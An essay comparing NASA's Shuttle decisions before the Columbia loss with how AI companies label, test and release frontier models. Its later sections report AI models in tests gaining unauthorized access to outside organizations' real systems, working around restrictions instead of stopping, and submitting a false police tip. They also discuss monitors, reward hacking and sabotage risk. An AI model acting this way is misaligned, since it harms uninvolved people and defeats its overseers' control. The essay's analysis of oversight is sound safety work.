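Debris hit Atlantis on STS-27, only the second flight after the Challenger accident. The damage showed what an impact could do, although the debris was not foam. The crew looked at the orbiter's underside with a camera on the robot arm, and the commander, Robert Gibson, said it looked as if someone had "blasted" it with a shotgun. The missing tile happened to lie over a thick aluminium plate, which may have been all that stopped hot gas from burning through.

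NASA classed most large foam losses as in-flight anomalies. Its rules then required engineers to solve the problem, or show that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew, before the next launch. After STS-7 they closed the anomaly once technicians had repaired the tiles. In 1990 managers began describing foam damage as a "turnaround" issue, one that mattered because repairs took time between flights. In 1992 NASA launched a mission before it had closed the foam anomaly from the previous one. By 1993 it was closing cases on the grounds that such damage was "in-family". The board recognised this as another case of the normalization of deviance that Vaughan had described in the O-ring decisions.

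NASA came to confuse an "accepted risk", a real threat that managers had decided to tolerate, with something that was "not a safety-of-flight issue", which was supposed to be no threat at all. After STS-50, one NASA office classified the foam as an accepted risk and another classified it as not a safety-of-flight issue, and the agency did not resolve the contradiction for ten years.

The managers had some evidence on their side. Engineers had repeatedly tried to fix the foam, and every orbiter it hit had returned safely. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated that tile failures would destroy an orbiter about once in 1,000 flights, with debris responsible for 40 percent of that risk, or about one loss in 2,500 flights. But they had little data, and they studied only the tiles, not the carbon panels on the front edges of the wings. They also found that 15 percent of the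 tiled area accounted for about 85 percent of the risk, so the result of a strike depended heavily on where it landed. A series of harmless strikes might only mean that the debris had missed the most dangerous places.

### The decision to keep flying

Atlantis took off on STS-112 on 7 October 2002. About half a minute later, foam from the left ramp hit the ring that joined a booster to the tank, leaving a hole four inches wide and three inches deep in the ring's insulation. The engineers who reviewed the launch pictures recommended classing the loss as an in-flight anomaly. Managers under Ron Dittemore, who ran the Shuttle programme, declined, although NASA had classed every earlier ramp loss it had noticed that way. They asked the tank's engineers to find the cause and propose a fix by 5 December.

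The next mission, STS-113, was due to launch on 10 November to bring home a station crew who would otherwise exceed their 180-day limit in space. A long delay would also have threatened the schedule for Node 2. NASA later postponed the deadline for the foam study until after the following mission, Columbia's STS-107.

At the Flight Readiness Review for STS-113 on 31 October, the manager of the tank project argued that it was safe to fly. He said that foam had never caused dangerous damage, that experienced workers had applied it, and that the ramp's design and manufacture had not changed. The design had changed, however, and the rest of his argument was in effect that the next tank was as likely to lose foam as the earlier ones.

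NASA's headquarters safety office put the chance that the ramps would keep their foam at 99 percent. It counted only the last 61 flights, which left out three earlier losses, and it included the right-hand ramp, where no one had ever observed a loss. NASA already knew that the left ramp had lost foam on four of 111 flights, or about one in 28, even assuming it lost none on the flights without good pictures.

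The argument that foam had never caused a disaster was even weaker. A large piece of ramp foam was known to have come off on only four of the 111 flights, so the rest gave no evidence of what such a piece could do. Four flights, the same number as the test flights of 1981 and 1982, were far too few to show that the danger was low.

The reviewers agreed to call the foam an accepted risk and approved the launch. Linda Ham, a senior Shuttle manager who was at the meeting, wrote to Dittemore the following January that the "rationale was lousy then and still is".

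STS-113 launched at night, so NASA had no pictures showing whether its tank had lost foam. The papers for Columbia's readiness review did not mention the damage on STS-112. Managers had not classed the damage as an anomaly, so the rules did not require them to discuss it. Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and 82 seconds later a piece of foam from the left bipod ramp struck its left wing.

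## The Columbia board's finding and the dispute about it, 2003 onward

The foam struck and punctured a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing. Nobody noticed the strike until engineers reviewed the launch films the next day, and the crew completed a 16-day science mission that met all its objectives. On 1 February 2003, during re-entry, air probably hotter than 5,000 °F entered through the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure from the inside. Columbia went out of control over Texas at more than 10,000 miles an hour and broke up, about 16 minutes before it was due to land. All seven crew members died.

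### What the board found

The 13-member Columbia Accident Investigation Board, led by the retired admiral Hal Gehman, worked for nearly seven months and gave the organizational causes of the accident as much weight as the foam. One of those causes was the "mischaracterization of the Shuttle as operational rather than developmental". In the same sentence, the board listed the compromises NASA made to win approval for the Shuttle, years of scarce resources, shifting priorities, schedule pressure and the lack of an agreed national vision for human spaceflight. The board did not rank these causes, so its report doesn't show that the label alone caused the accident.

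The Columbia Accident Investigation Board argued for this finding across five chapters. In Chapter 1, the board wrote that politics and economics had given the Shuttle a role its technology could not support. It said the Shuttle was still in its "early flight-test stage" after 1982, with engineers learning from every mission while managers tried to fly more often. In Chapter 5, which covers the years after Challenger, the board found that NASA was using a developmental vehicle "in an operational mode". As evidence of the agency's assumptions, it quoted William Readdy, a senior official, who testified in September 2001 that NASA had cut the Shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five.

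In Chapter 7, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) connected these assumptions to Columbia's last mission and repeated the finding in the plural, as "mischaracterizations". The plural suits the history better, since Reagan called the Shuttle operational in 1982 and the Kraft report called it mature in 1995. Chapter 8 compares the Challenger and Columbia accidents, and Chapter 9 extends the argument to every spacecraft that carries people.

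### Decisions during the last mission

NASA had long treated foam damage as routine repair work. The board found that Columbia's managers decided the new strike was a maintenance problem long before anyone analysed it. Test engineers would have tried to explain the damage before deciding what it meant.

The Debris Assessment Team, a group of engineers trying to work out how bad the damage was, asked for pictures of the wing. Shuttle managers refused. In her chapter of *NASA Cultures*, Diane Vaughan explains that Columbia would have had to turn for a satellite to photograph it, which would have lengthened the mission and perhaps delayed an important later launch. The engineers then had to prove that the strike was dangerous without the pictures that might have proved it. The board called this the reverse of how a good safety culture works, because managers should have had to show that Columbia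 was safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same demand to prove danger the night before Challenger's launch.

Without pictures, the team relied on Crater, a computer model of debris damage. The piece of foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was meant for. The Boeing engineers in Houston who ran Crater had recently taken over the work from a more experienced group in California. This was the first mission they had analysed without that group's guidance, and nobody asked the group for help. Three months earlier, the Shuttle programme had predicted that transferring the work would increase risk.

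The team's briefing to the engineers who supported the flight took 40 minutes. The Mission Management Team, which made the decisions, heard a three-minute version. Its leader hurried the meetings towards the conclusion that there was no threat to the flight. Other engineers at two NASA centers exchanged worried emails about what the damage might do during landing, but these never reached her team.

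Safety staff attended these meetings but said very little. The Shuttle programme manager had one safety employee and bought the rest of the safety work from NASA's centers, so the safety engineers depended on funding from the programme they were supposed to check. One official in Houston represented his center, the programme and NASA headquarters at once, and had to independently assess his own work.

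The board documented all this from emails, slides, interviews and recordings of the meetings. It inferred that the cause was a belief that the Shuttle was operational, but other explanations fit some of the same facts. Managers told the board that they could not have helped the crew anyway. They had never studied whether they could, but anyone who believed they could not would have seen little point in taking pictures, whether or not the Shuttle was operational. Even before the first flight, when everyone agreed that the Shuttle was experimental, engineers had begun to treat tile damage as a maintenance issue.

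The belief that the Shuttle was operational did not stop managers from acting on a danger they recognised. In the summer of 2002 they grounded the fleet for four months because of cracks in the metal liners of the engines' propellant lines. The board's explanation therefore works best for the cuts in inspections and safety staff, which NASA's advisers had openly justified by the Shuttle's maturity. It is less convincing for the refusal to photograph the wing, because the managers' past experience with foam probably mattered more there.

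### The recommendations

The board made 29 recommendations, and the journalist Graham Warwick reported that NASA had to carry out 15 of them before it could fly again. Most of these dealt with the physical cause of the accident. They called for NASA to prevent foam loss, film launches better and give crews a way to inspect and repair the heat shield in orbit.

The board's main organizational recommendation was a technical authority independent of the Shuttle programme. It would set the technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check for itself that each Shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The Shuttle's managers had declined to class the foam loss on STS-112 as an anomaly. Under this arrangement, the technical authority would have made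 that decision.

In *A Look Ahead* (2003), the last part of its report, the board wrote that "all human spaceflight must be viewed as a developmental activity". Its reasons were that launch and re-entry are very dangerous and that people have little experience of them. Countries had launched only about 4,500 rockets towards orbit since 1957, whereas manufacturers built more than a million aircraft in the first 50 years of aviation. Rockets of every type still failed 2 to 5 percent of the time.

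These reasons stretch the meaning of "developmental". A vehicle can be dangerous even when its engineers understand it well, and the board did not say what would have to happen before a spacecraft stopped being developmental. Its advice amounts to a permanent rule for crewed flights. That rule is useful to an agency that has twice declared a vehicle ready too soon, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of two crewed vehicles needs closer watching.

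The board also told NASA to recertify the Shuttle before flying it beyond 2010, by re-examining everything from its materials to the complete system. At the time, NASA planned to fly it until 2020 or later. The orbiters had made few flights for their age, but inspectors had found signs of corrosion, and the carbon panels were losing mass. NASA had also certified some components by analysis instead of testing, and the board wanted recertification to correct this.

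### "Not inherently unsafe"

In the same chapter, the board judged that the Shuttle was "not inherently unsafe", although it had called the vehicle "inherently vulnerable" in Chapter 1. The two judgements are compatible if the first means that careful operators could fly the Shuttle safely. The X-15 was also experimental, and its crews relied on thorough inspections after every flight. The board added that NASA needed to follow its recommendations to make the Shuttle "safe enough". It expected the shock of the accident to wear off and was not confident that renewed vigilance alone would keep the Shuttle safe for more than a few years.

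So the board's reassurance depended on changes that NASA had not yet made. The board also never said how much risk was acceptable. It considered recommending that NASA ground the Shuttle permanently but decided against it, partly because the board was committed to continuing human space exploration. Someone who cared less about sending people into space could accept all the board's evidence and still think the Shuttle should stop flying.

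### Was NASA held to the wrong standard?

The board used research on high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents, to judge NASA's management. The political scientist Todd La Porte, in his chapter of *NASA Cultures*, lists their features, including technical skill, strict quality checks, backup arrangements and rewards for people who report errors. The board also used normal accident theory, which holds that complex systems will sometimes fail however well people manage them. It admitted that neither theory fitted the accident entirely, but called high-reliability theory "extremely useful" for describing the culture NASA should have.

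Boin and Schulman (2008), in *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture*, replied that the board had misread this research. They argued that NASA's human spaceflight programmes had never been high-reliability organizations and never could be, and proposed judging such programmes instead as "reliability-seeking" organizations.

The board's own examples partly support this objection. One of its models was the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Shuttle missions had spent about three years in orbit in total. The Navy could base its training and procedures on long experience with a mature technology, while NASA was still finding basic faults in the Shuttle's wiring after 18 years. If the Shuttle was as developmental as the board believed, NASA lacked the experience that made the Navy's methods work so well.

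The board also held up as a model the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checked the Air Force's rockets before launch. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for rockets launched this way, against 14.6 percent for commercial ones. But the Shuttle already had a better record than the Air Force's rockets, having failed on two of 113 flights, or 1.8 percent. These comparisons are rough, because the Air Force's rockets carried no crews and the commercial ones may have differed in ways unrelated to checking.

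Boin and Schulman's criticism weakens the board's benchmark more than its main recommendation. There is a good case for taking the authority to grant waivers away from the people responsible for the schedule, even when a technology is immature. The case may be stronger then, because managers have less evidence about which waivers are dangerous.

The theory also has critics among safety engineers. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) argues that normal accident theory and high-reliability theory both define important ideas poorly, and that researchers have confused reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does its job every time, but reliable parts can still make a dangerous system. On Columbia's last launch, the external tank supplied the engines as it should but also shed the foam that led to the loss of the orbiter.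 An earlier version of the argument, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), concludes that high-reliability research is of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. The argument supports one of the board's less famous recommendations, that NASA include the orbiter in the work of the office that was supposed to consider the Shuttle as a whole but did not cover it.

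Even the idea that NASA had one culture is doubtful. ASK Magazine (2013), NASA's management journal, reports that most of the agency's centers adopted systems engineering, a formal way of coordinating and reviewing designs. Along with other new methods, it helped cut failures of robotic spacecraft from about 50 percent to between 5 and 10 percent. But Wernher von Braun's rocket team at Marshall avoided systems engineering and was also very reliable.

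### Money, politics and design

Other writers put more of the blame on decisions outside the Shuttle programme. FlightGlobal's *The Columbia Shuttle disaster was a symptom* points to the country's lack of a clear purpose for human spaceflight, and blames the cost of the space station for the Shuttle's shrinking budget in the 1990s. *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* criticises NASA's "faster, better, cheaper" policy of the same period, which led the agency to dismantle its traditional reliability engineering. The Shuttle's design may also be to blame, since NASA had mounted a fragile heat shield next to a foam-covered tank and given the crew no way to escape.

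The board mentioned nearly all of these causes, so the dispute is mostly about which mattered most. Each calls for a different remedy. If the design was mainly at fault, better management could only postpone another accident, and the country needed a new vehicle. If money was the problem, Congress and the White House could do more about it than any new office inside NASA. The "operational" label is connected to both causes because it had helped persuade politicians that the Shuttle could run on less money and that they could put off replacing it.

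### Would a better label have been enough?

NASA had already changed how it described the Shuttle after the Challenger accident. Richard Truly said the agency would always have to treat it as a test programme, and Vaughan reports that officials repeatedly told the press it would always be experimental. Within a few years, NASA was again cutting safety staff and planning around fixed dates. Vaughan was the main author of the board's chapter comparing the two accidents, so her agreement with its conclusions isn't independent evidence, but the sequence of events is clear enough without her account.

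An essay published by SpaceRef argues that if leaders promote safety on "organizational bumper stickers" but constantly talk about schedules and savings, workers soon learn that schedules and savings are what count. By contrast, the writer Andrew Chaikin, in remarks published by NASA, emphasizes "the stories we tell ourselves". He explains the Challenger accident by pointing to NASA's promise, made to itself as well as to Congress, that spaceflight would be routine and affordable.

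Both are probably right, because a wrong label can do harm more easily than a right one can do good. Calling the Shuttle operational gave managers a reason to remove inspections, but changing the label to experimental could not restore them unless somebody also paid for the inspectors and let them stop a launch. The word "developmental" would probably not have got the engineers the pictures they wanted during Columbia's last mission. A rule requiring pictures after any large debris strike might have, and so might a technical authority with the power to order them.

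### Return to flight

NASA promised to carry out the board's recommendations but struggled with the organizational ones. According to Vaughan, it began designing a new engineering and safety center before the report came out, then discovered that this was not the independent authority the board had in mind. Many insiders resisted the board's version. On 16 December 2003, NASA also invited companies to bid for a three-year project to study and change its culture. Bids were due on 6 January, though NASA later extended the deadline by ten days. Vaughan thought this schedule confirmed what the board had said about NASA and deadlines.

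A separate task group checked whether NASA had met the 15 conditions for flying again. In the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (2005), Daniel Crippen (not Robert Crippen of STS-1) and six other members added critical observations. They praised the workforce and agreed that many of the improvements were real, but they found that NASA had moved the launch date more than a dozen times and had always set it less than a year ahead. Engineers told them they would have chosen different solutions if they had known that the fleet would be grounded for over two years. One example was the boom of sensors for inspecting the heat shield, which NASA picked partly because it could be ready quickly.

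Crippen and colleagues also saw old habits of reasoning at NASA, which accepted the risk that ice would damage two doors on the orbiter's underside because ice had never caused critical damage there before. At a certification review in February 2005, a senior manager said that "Items don't have to be certified to fly", and nobody at the table objected. The seven members repeated the board's view that the Shuttle was not inherently unsafe, but added that NASA would have to treat it as developmental to the end because the last flight would be as risky as any before it.

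They wrote this before Discovery launched on STS-114 on 26 July 2005. During the climb, the redesigned tank lost another large piece of foam, which missed the orbiter. After a similar loss in 2002, managers had launched the next mission within weeks. This time they stopped flying until July 2006 and removed the foam ramp that the piece had come from. That is the best evidence that the accident changed how NASA responded to warning signs when no harm had resulted.

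The Shuttle flew 22 times after the Columbia accident, mostly to finish the space station, and every crew came home. Astronauts inspected the heat shield in orbit on each mission. When a crew went to repair the Hubble telescope in 2009, a second Shuttle stood ready to rescue them because they could not have reached the station for shelter. The 22 safe flights are only weak evidence that these measures made the vehicle safer. If the risk had stayed at its earlier level of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been 68 percent. At NASA's later estimate of 1 in 90, it was 78 percent.

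By then the government had already decided to retire the Shuttle. In January 2004 President Bush announced that NASA would complete the station, stop flying the Shuttle in 2010 and build a new spacecraft to take astronauts back to the Moon. NASA did not have enough money to build the new spacecraft and keep flying the Shuttle past 2010. The board had wanted the Shuttle recertified before it flew beyond that year, so retiring it on time would make that large and expensive job unnecessary. Delays pushed the last three missions into 2011. Atlantis landed in Florida on 21 July after the final one, and for nearly nine years afterwards American astronauts could reach the station only on Russian rockets.

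## How AI developers label and release frontier models, 2019–2026

AI companies relabel their products often, and with much less ceremony than NASA, which changed the Shuttle's official status on a fixed date with the President present. Each company decides when to release its frontier model to the public and what to call the release. "Preview", "beta" and "experimental" usually mean the company is still trying the product out. "General availability" means the company offers it as finished, typically with customer support and some commitment to keep it running. These labels come from ordinary software, where customers mainly want to know whether a program will crash or change without notice. Nobody designed them to show how well a company understands what its model will do.

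Companies report a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release in a separate document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers misuse, safety when the model operates a computer, and "reward hacking", which means getting a high score without properly doing the task. It also includes Anthropic's first detailed assessment of whether a model might act against its makers' intentions. Developers write these documents about their own models, much as NASA certified its own Shuttle.

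### From staged release to "research preview"

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In the model's documentation, OpenAI told developers that it did not support "use-cases that require the generated text to be true".

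OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020 as a private beta. People had to apply for access, and OpenAI kept the model on its own servers, where it could monitor use and revoke access. The waiting list lasted until November 2021.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without a waiting list. The company called it a "research preview", made it free and asked users for feedback. In December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was "a mistake to be relying on it for anything important right now". Two months later OpenAI began selling subscriptions, while the free version still carried the preview label. Later in 2023 the company replaced the label with a short warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but it never announced that the test was over.

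| Model or product | Date | Label at release | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February–November 2019 | Staged release | Anyone, but only smaller versions at first |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | Private beta | Approved applicants |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | "Research preview" | Anyone who signed up |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | "Experimental" | Subscribers, then all users of Google's app within days |
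| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | "Preview" for developers | Developers and users of Google's app from the first day |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | Preview | Selected organizations |

By 2025, a model's release label was a poor guide to who could use it. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro to everyone with its free app before publishing a model card, its name for a system card. A Google official told TechCrunch that the company had not yet published the card because the release was experimental, and that it would do so at general availability. Google published a short card in April, after critics objected. During the Shuttle's test phase, each flight had carried only two trained pilots, both in ejection seats. Google, by contrast, used "experimental" to justify publishing less about a model that was already open to the public. Anthropic used "preview" more strictly, limiting Claude Mythos Preview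 to selected organizations.

### Advertising and terms of service

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025 as its "smartest, fastest, most useful model yet". Under OpenAI's terms of use at the time, customers agreed not to treat the model's answers as "a sole source of truth" or as a substitute for professional advice. They also agreed not to use what it wrote about a person to make important decisions about that person, such as those on credit, employment or medical care.

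The other companies also combined praise with caution. In May 2025 Anthropic called Claude Opus 4 "the world's best coding model", while warning in its consumer terms that answers might be wrong even when their detail made them look accurate, and telling users to check them independently. That November, Google called Gemini 3 "our most intelligent model". In its developer terms, it said the Gemini service included "experimental technology" and told developers not to rely on it for medical, legal or financial advice.

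A company can truthfully advertise a model as the best available at writing software and also warn that it makes serious mistakes, because "best" only compares it with its rivals. Reagan's "routine" was a stronger claim, because it meant that the Shuttle itself was dependable. The advertisement and the disclaimer are harder to reconcile when a company recommends a model for work its terms warn about. OpenAI called GPT-5 its best model yet for health questions, although users had agreed not to use it in place of professional advice.

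In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) criticise the AI industry for leaving responsibility for safety to its customers and the developers who build on its models. The industry's terms of service are a fair example of this. A programmer can often check the code a model writes by running it, but a patient may have no way to check its medical advice.

The Shuttle's history suggests five questions about releases like these: whether developers claim more in the label than their tests show, whether they understand one release before issuing the next, whether outsiders depend on the product, how anomalies are handled, and whether the people exposed to the risks know the product's status.

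### What the tests can support

Kroll and colleagues argue that good test scores do not show that an AI system is safe. A score describes the model, which is only one component, whereas accidents often come from how components, users and organizations interact. NASA's evidence for the Shuttle's safety had the same weakness in 1981, because the agency had certified the Shuttle in parts.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. Results also depend heavily on the test. In *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne summarises the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. On one measure, the final model failed 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. When testers wrote the beginning of the model's response, it took destructive actions in 18 to 25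 percent of cases. Anthropic's monitoring found that it got round restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses. These figures measure different things, and a customer cannot tell from any of them how often the model will fail at the customer's own work.

Outsiders cannot always check a developer's tests. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said that it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed the fix. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, could not verify the final version of the safeguards.

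There is also evidence that developers sometimes claim less than they could. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model was capable enough to need them. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its models of that summer posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models take on their own that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report leaves out harm that people cause deliberately, and the company was judging its own product. Even so, Anthropic accepted the burden of showing that its models were safe, while NASA's managers accepted no such burden for the shuttle after foam struck Columbia.

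Developers therefore claim very little through their release labels. A company that uses "general availability" is making a commercial promise and has not said that its model is well understood. In their advertising, companies claim more than their tests support, especially when they encourage people to rely on a model for work where users cannot catch its mistakes.

### The time between releases

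Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, counted it as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. When NASA was launching a Shuttle about every six weeks, it struggled to analyse the flights in time.

Releasing four models quickly doesn't by itself show that Google failed to understand them. They belong to one generation and may have a lot in common, and testers can run a model thousands of times in less time than engineers need to take apart one booster.

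An incident at Anthropic is clearer evidence of a problem. In January 2026, during a cybersecurity test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company discovered this only in August. By then it knew that three other models had done something similar, all in tests built by the same partner. If somebody had read the January record promptly, Anthropic might have corrected the test setup much earlier. NASA likewise reviewed Challenger's last launch before it had the inspection results from the previous flight, though that delay was only days.

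OpenAI has slowed down over safety concerns about its models, whereas NASA never grounded the Shuttle over its O-rings before the Challenger accident. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, in an interview quoted by thezvi, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold until it had new safeguards. WMMB-AM's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, the model did not meet the company's safety standards.

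These pauses show that a release date can move, but OpenAI chose both the standard and the length of the pause, so they don't establish how much a company has to understand before it releases a model.

### Reach and dependence

OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. At that scale, a fault that harmed one user in a million each week would harm 1,200 people weekly. A company could run a very large test programme without ever seeing such a fault.

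When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. So many people objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Some had built their work around the old model, and others had grown attached to it. Their objections are better evidence of dependence than a large number of users, since many users could do without the product.

Many American satellites could fly only on the Shuttle, so the United States depended on it more rigidly than customers depend on ChatGPT. ChatGPT has strong competitors, and many customers could switch quickly, but switching helps only if the competitor's model doesn't have the same fault. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that their models had broken into real systems during tests, which suggests that some weaknesses are common to the industry.

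### Anomalies in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that its models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. It encouraged other developers to conduct similar reviews. TechSpot reports that the three incidents took place in six of 141,006 test runs.

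Anthropic's models were supposed to attack simulated targets and were told they had no internet access. But Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected. The models also ran without the safeguards of the public versions, which is normal in such tests. Anthropic called the incidents a failure of operational security and acknowledged that its models were not "perfectly aligned".

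The first search had missed some records, including those containing the January incident. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million records, and an initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

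That result is reassuring, but four successes in four attempts are weak evidence, as they were for the Shuttle in 1982. By the formula for a run of successes, a search that missed 53 percent of such incidents would still have a 5 percent chance of catching all four. Anthropic also knew about these four in advance, and an unfamiliar kind of incident might be harder to spot. METR's investigation is therefore a valuable check. For an initial eight weeks, Anthropic gave METR access to other records and allowed employees to share confidential information with it.

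Anthropic had already changed its procedures. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that watches for attempts to leave a test environment or for unexpected internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also found other mistakes in the setup of its test environments, some of which models had exploited without compromising any outside system. NASA often recorded events of that kind as successes because nothing had gone wrong in the end.

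On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported more cases, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged these cases far less serious than the earlier break-ins and said they had had minimal effect. It briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. In most cases, the model could not finish a task as instructed and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that Anthropic thought clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but recognised that customers give models vague tasks every day.

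Anthropic was slow to notice at least one of these cases. In July a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covered the case in October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The harmless result does not excuse the delay, because Anthropic could not have known the result until it found the case.

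Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring were adequate. NASA, by contrast, usually kept flying while engineers studied the O-rings and the foam. On this evidence, Anthropic investigated the anomalies once it found them, and its main weakness was detecting them. Google's and OpenAI's records might look different under an equally thorough search.

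### Who knows that the product is unfinished

ChatGPT displays a warning that it "can make mistakes." This tells users more than some of NASA's publicity told passengers, but it has the same fault as the safety talks the teachers heard. The warning is equally true whether the model is wrong once in ten answers or once in 10,000, so it can't help users decide how far to trust the model on a particular question.

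System cards are public and contain failure rates, whereas NASA's managers published nothing comparable about the O-rings before the Challenger accident. But few users are likely to read a long technical document, and it might not cover the task they have in mind. Business customers are better placed to learn about the risks. Anthropic, for example, urged the organizations using Claude Mythos Preview not to run it unmonitored, the kind of specific warning a test programme gives its crews.

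The organizations whose systems the models entered were not taking part in the tests and had not agreed to them, and a warning on a chatbot's screen could not have reached them. Christa McAuliffe, by contrast, knew that she was boarding a spacecraft. In this respect the AI incidents are more like debris falling on people who live near a launch site.

### Drift or learning

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), Barkett, Graham and colleagues apply Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger accident to AI companies. They compare the accident with the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. They find four mechanisms in these disasters and argue that all four now operate together in AI development.

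| Mechanism | In the earlier disasters | In AI companies, according to Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's launch schedule made engineers prove that a flight was unsafe | Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle to a release |
| False assurance from success | Each safe flight with damaged O-rings made the next easier to approve | Each release without a catastrophe supports the next |
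| Structural secrecy | Workers at Three Mile Island dealt with faults informally, so warnings did not travel | Safety researchers' findings may not reach the people who decide on releases |
| Weak independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the regulator's safety work on the 737 MAX | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety tests |

Even when everyone acts in good faith, a company can complete every step of its safety process and still become more tolerant of risk. The people carrying out the process can gradually change what they consider acceptable, and more paperwork would not fix that.

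The evidence for the four mechanisms is uneven. Self-certification is easy to document because developers publish the policies they use to judge their own models. The claim that AI companies now make cautious employees prove their case is harder to support. Barkett and colleagues cite four works for it, three of them published between 2014 and 2018, before any of these companies sold a chatbot to the public. Those works explain why a race might reverse the burden of proof, but they can't show that it has happened.

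Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that "consistency is not proof". Researchers' resignations in protest and companies' revisions to their safety policies could reflect gradual decline, or organizations learning under difficult conditions. AI developers are also much more aware of such dangers than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage, and AI failures can be harder to identify than a burned O-ring. Barkett and colleagues suggest distinguishing decline from learning by looking at whether companies change their policies in response to competitors, which would indicate decline, or to new safety evidence.

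By that test the record is mixed. OpenAI paused and rebuilt its safeguards in 2026 after its models misbehaved, and Anthropic cut off internet access after finding faults, so both acted after new evidence. But in April 2025 OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge dangerous capabilities, to say that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to disclose any such adjustment publicly, but the provision still lets a competitor's conduct change what OpenAI considers safe enough.

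### Robinson's criticism and the case for gradual release

David Robinson helped draft that framework. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he spent three and a half years at OpenAI and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches. In an October 2026 Atlantic article explaining his resignation, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI was not taking the care he thought necessary as it sprinted from one launch to the next.

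The former OpenAI safety employee mainly objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which he said grow as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning".

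OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could "safely manage and secure". A spokesperson told Reuters that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra and the pauses in training support this. But OpenAI did not address Robinson's criticism, which was about the normal way of working between pauses.

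OpenAI had given a fuller defence in its July article on long-running models. The company had let some staff use a new model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not caught, sometimes working around restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI cut off access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over longer tasks and built a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, because a series of steps can be harmful even if each one looks acceptable.

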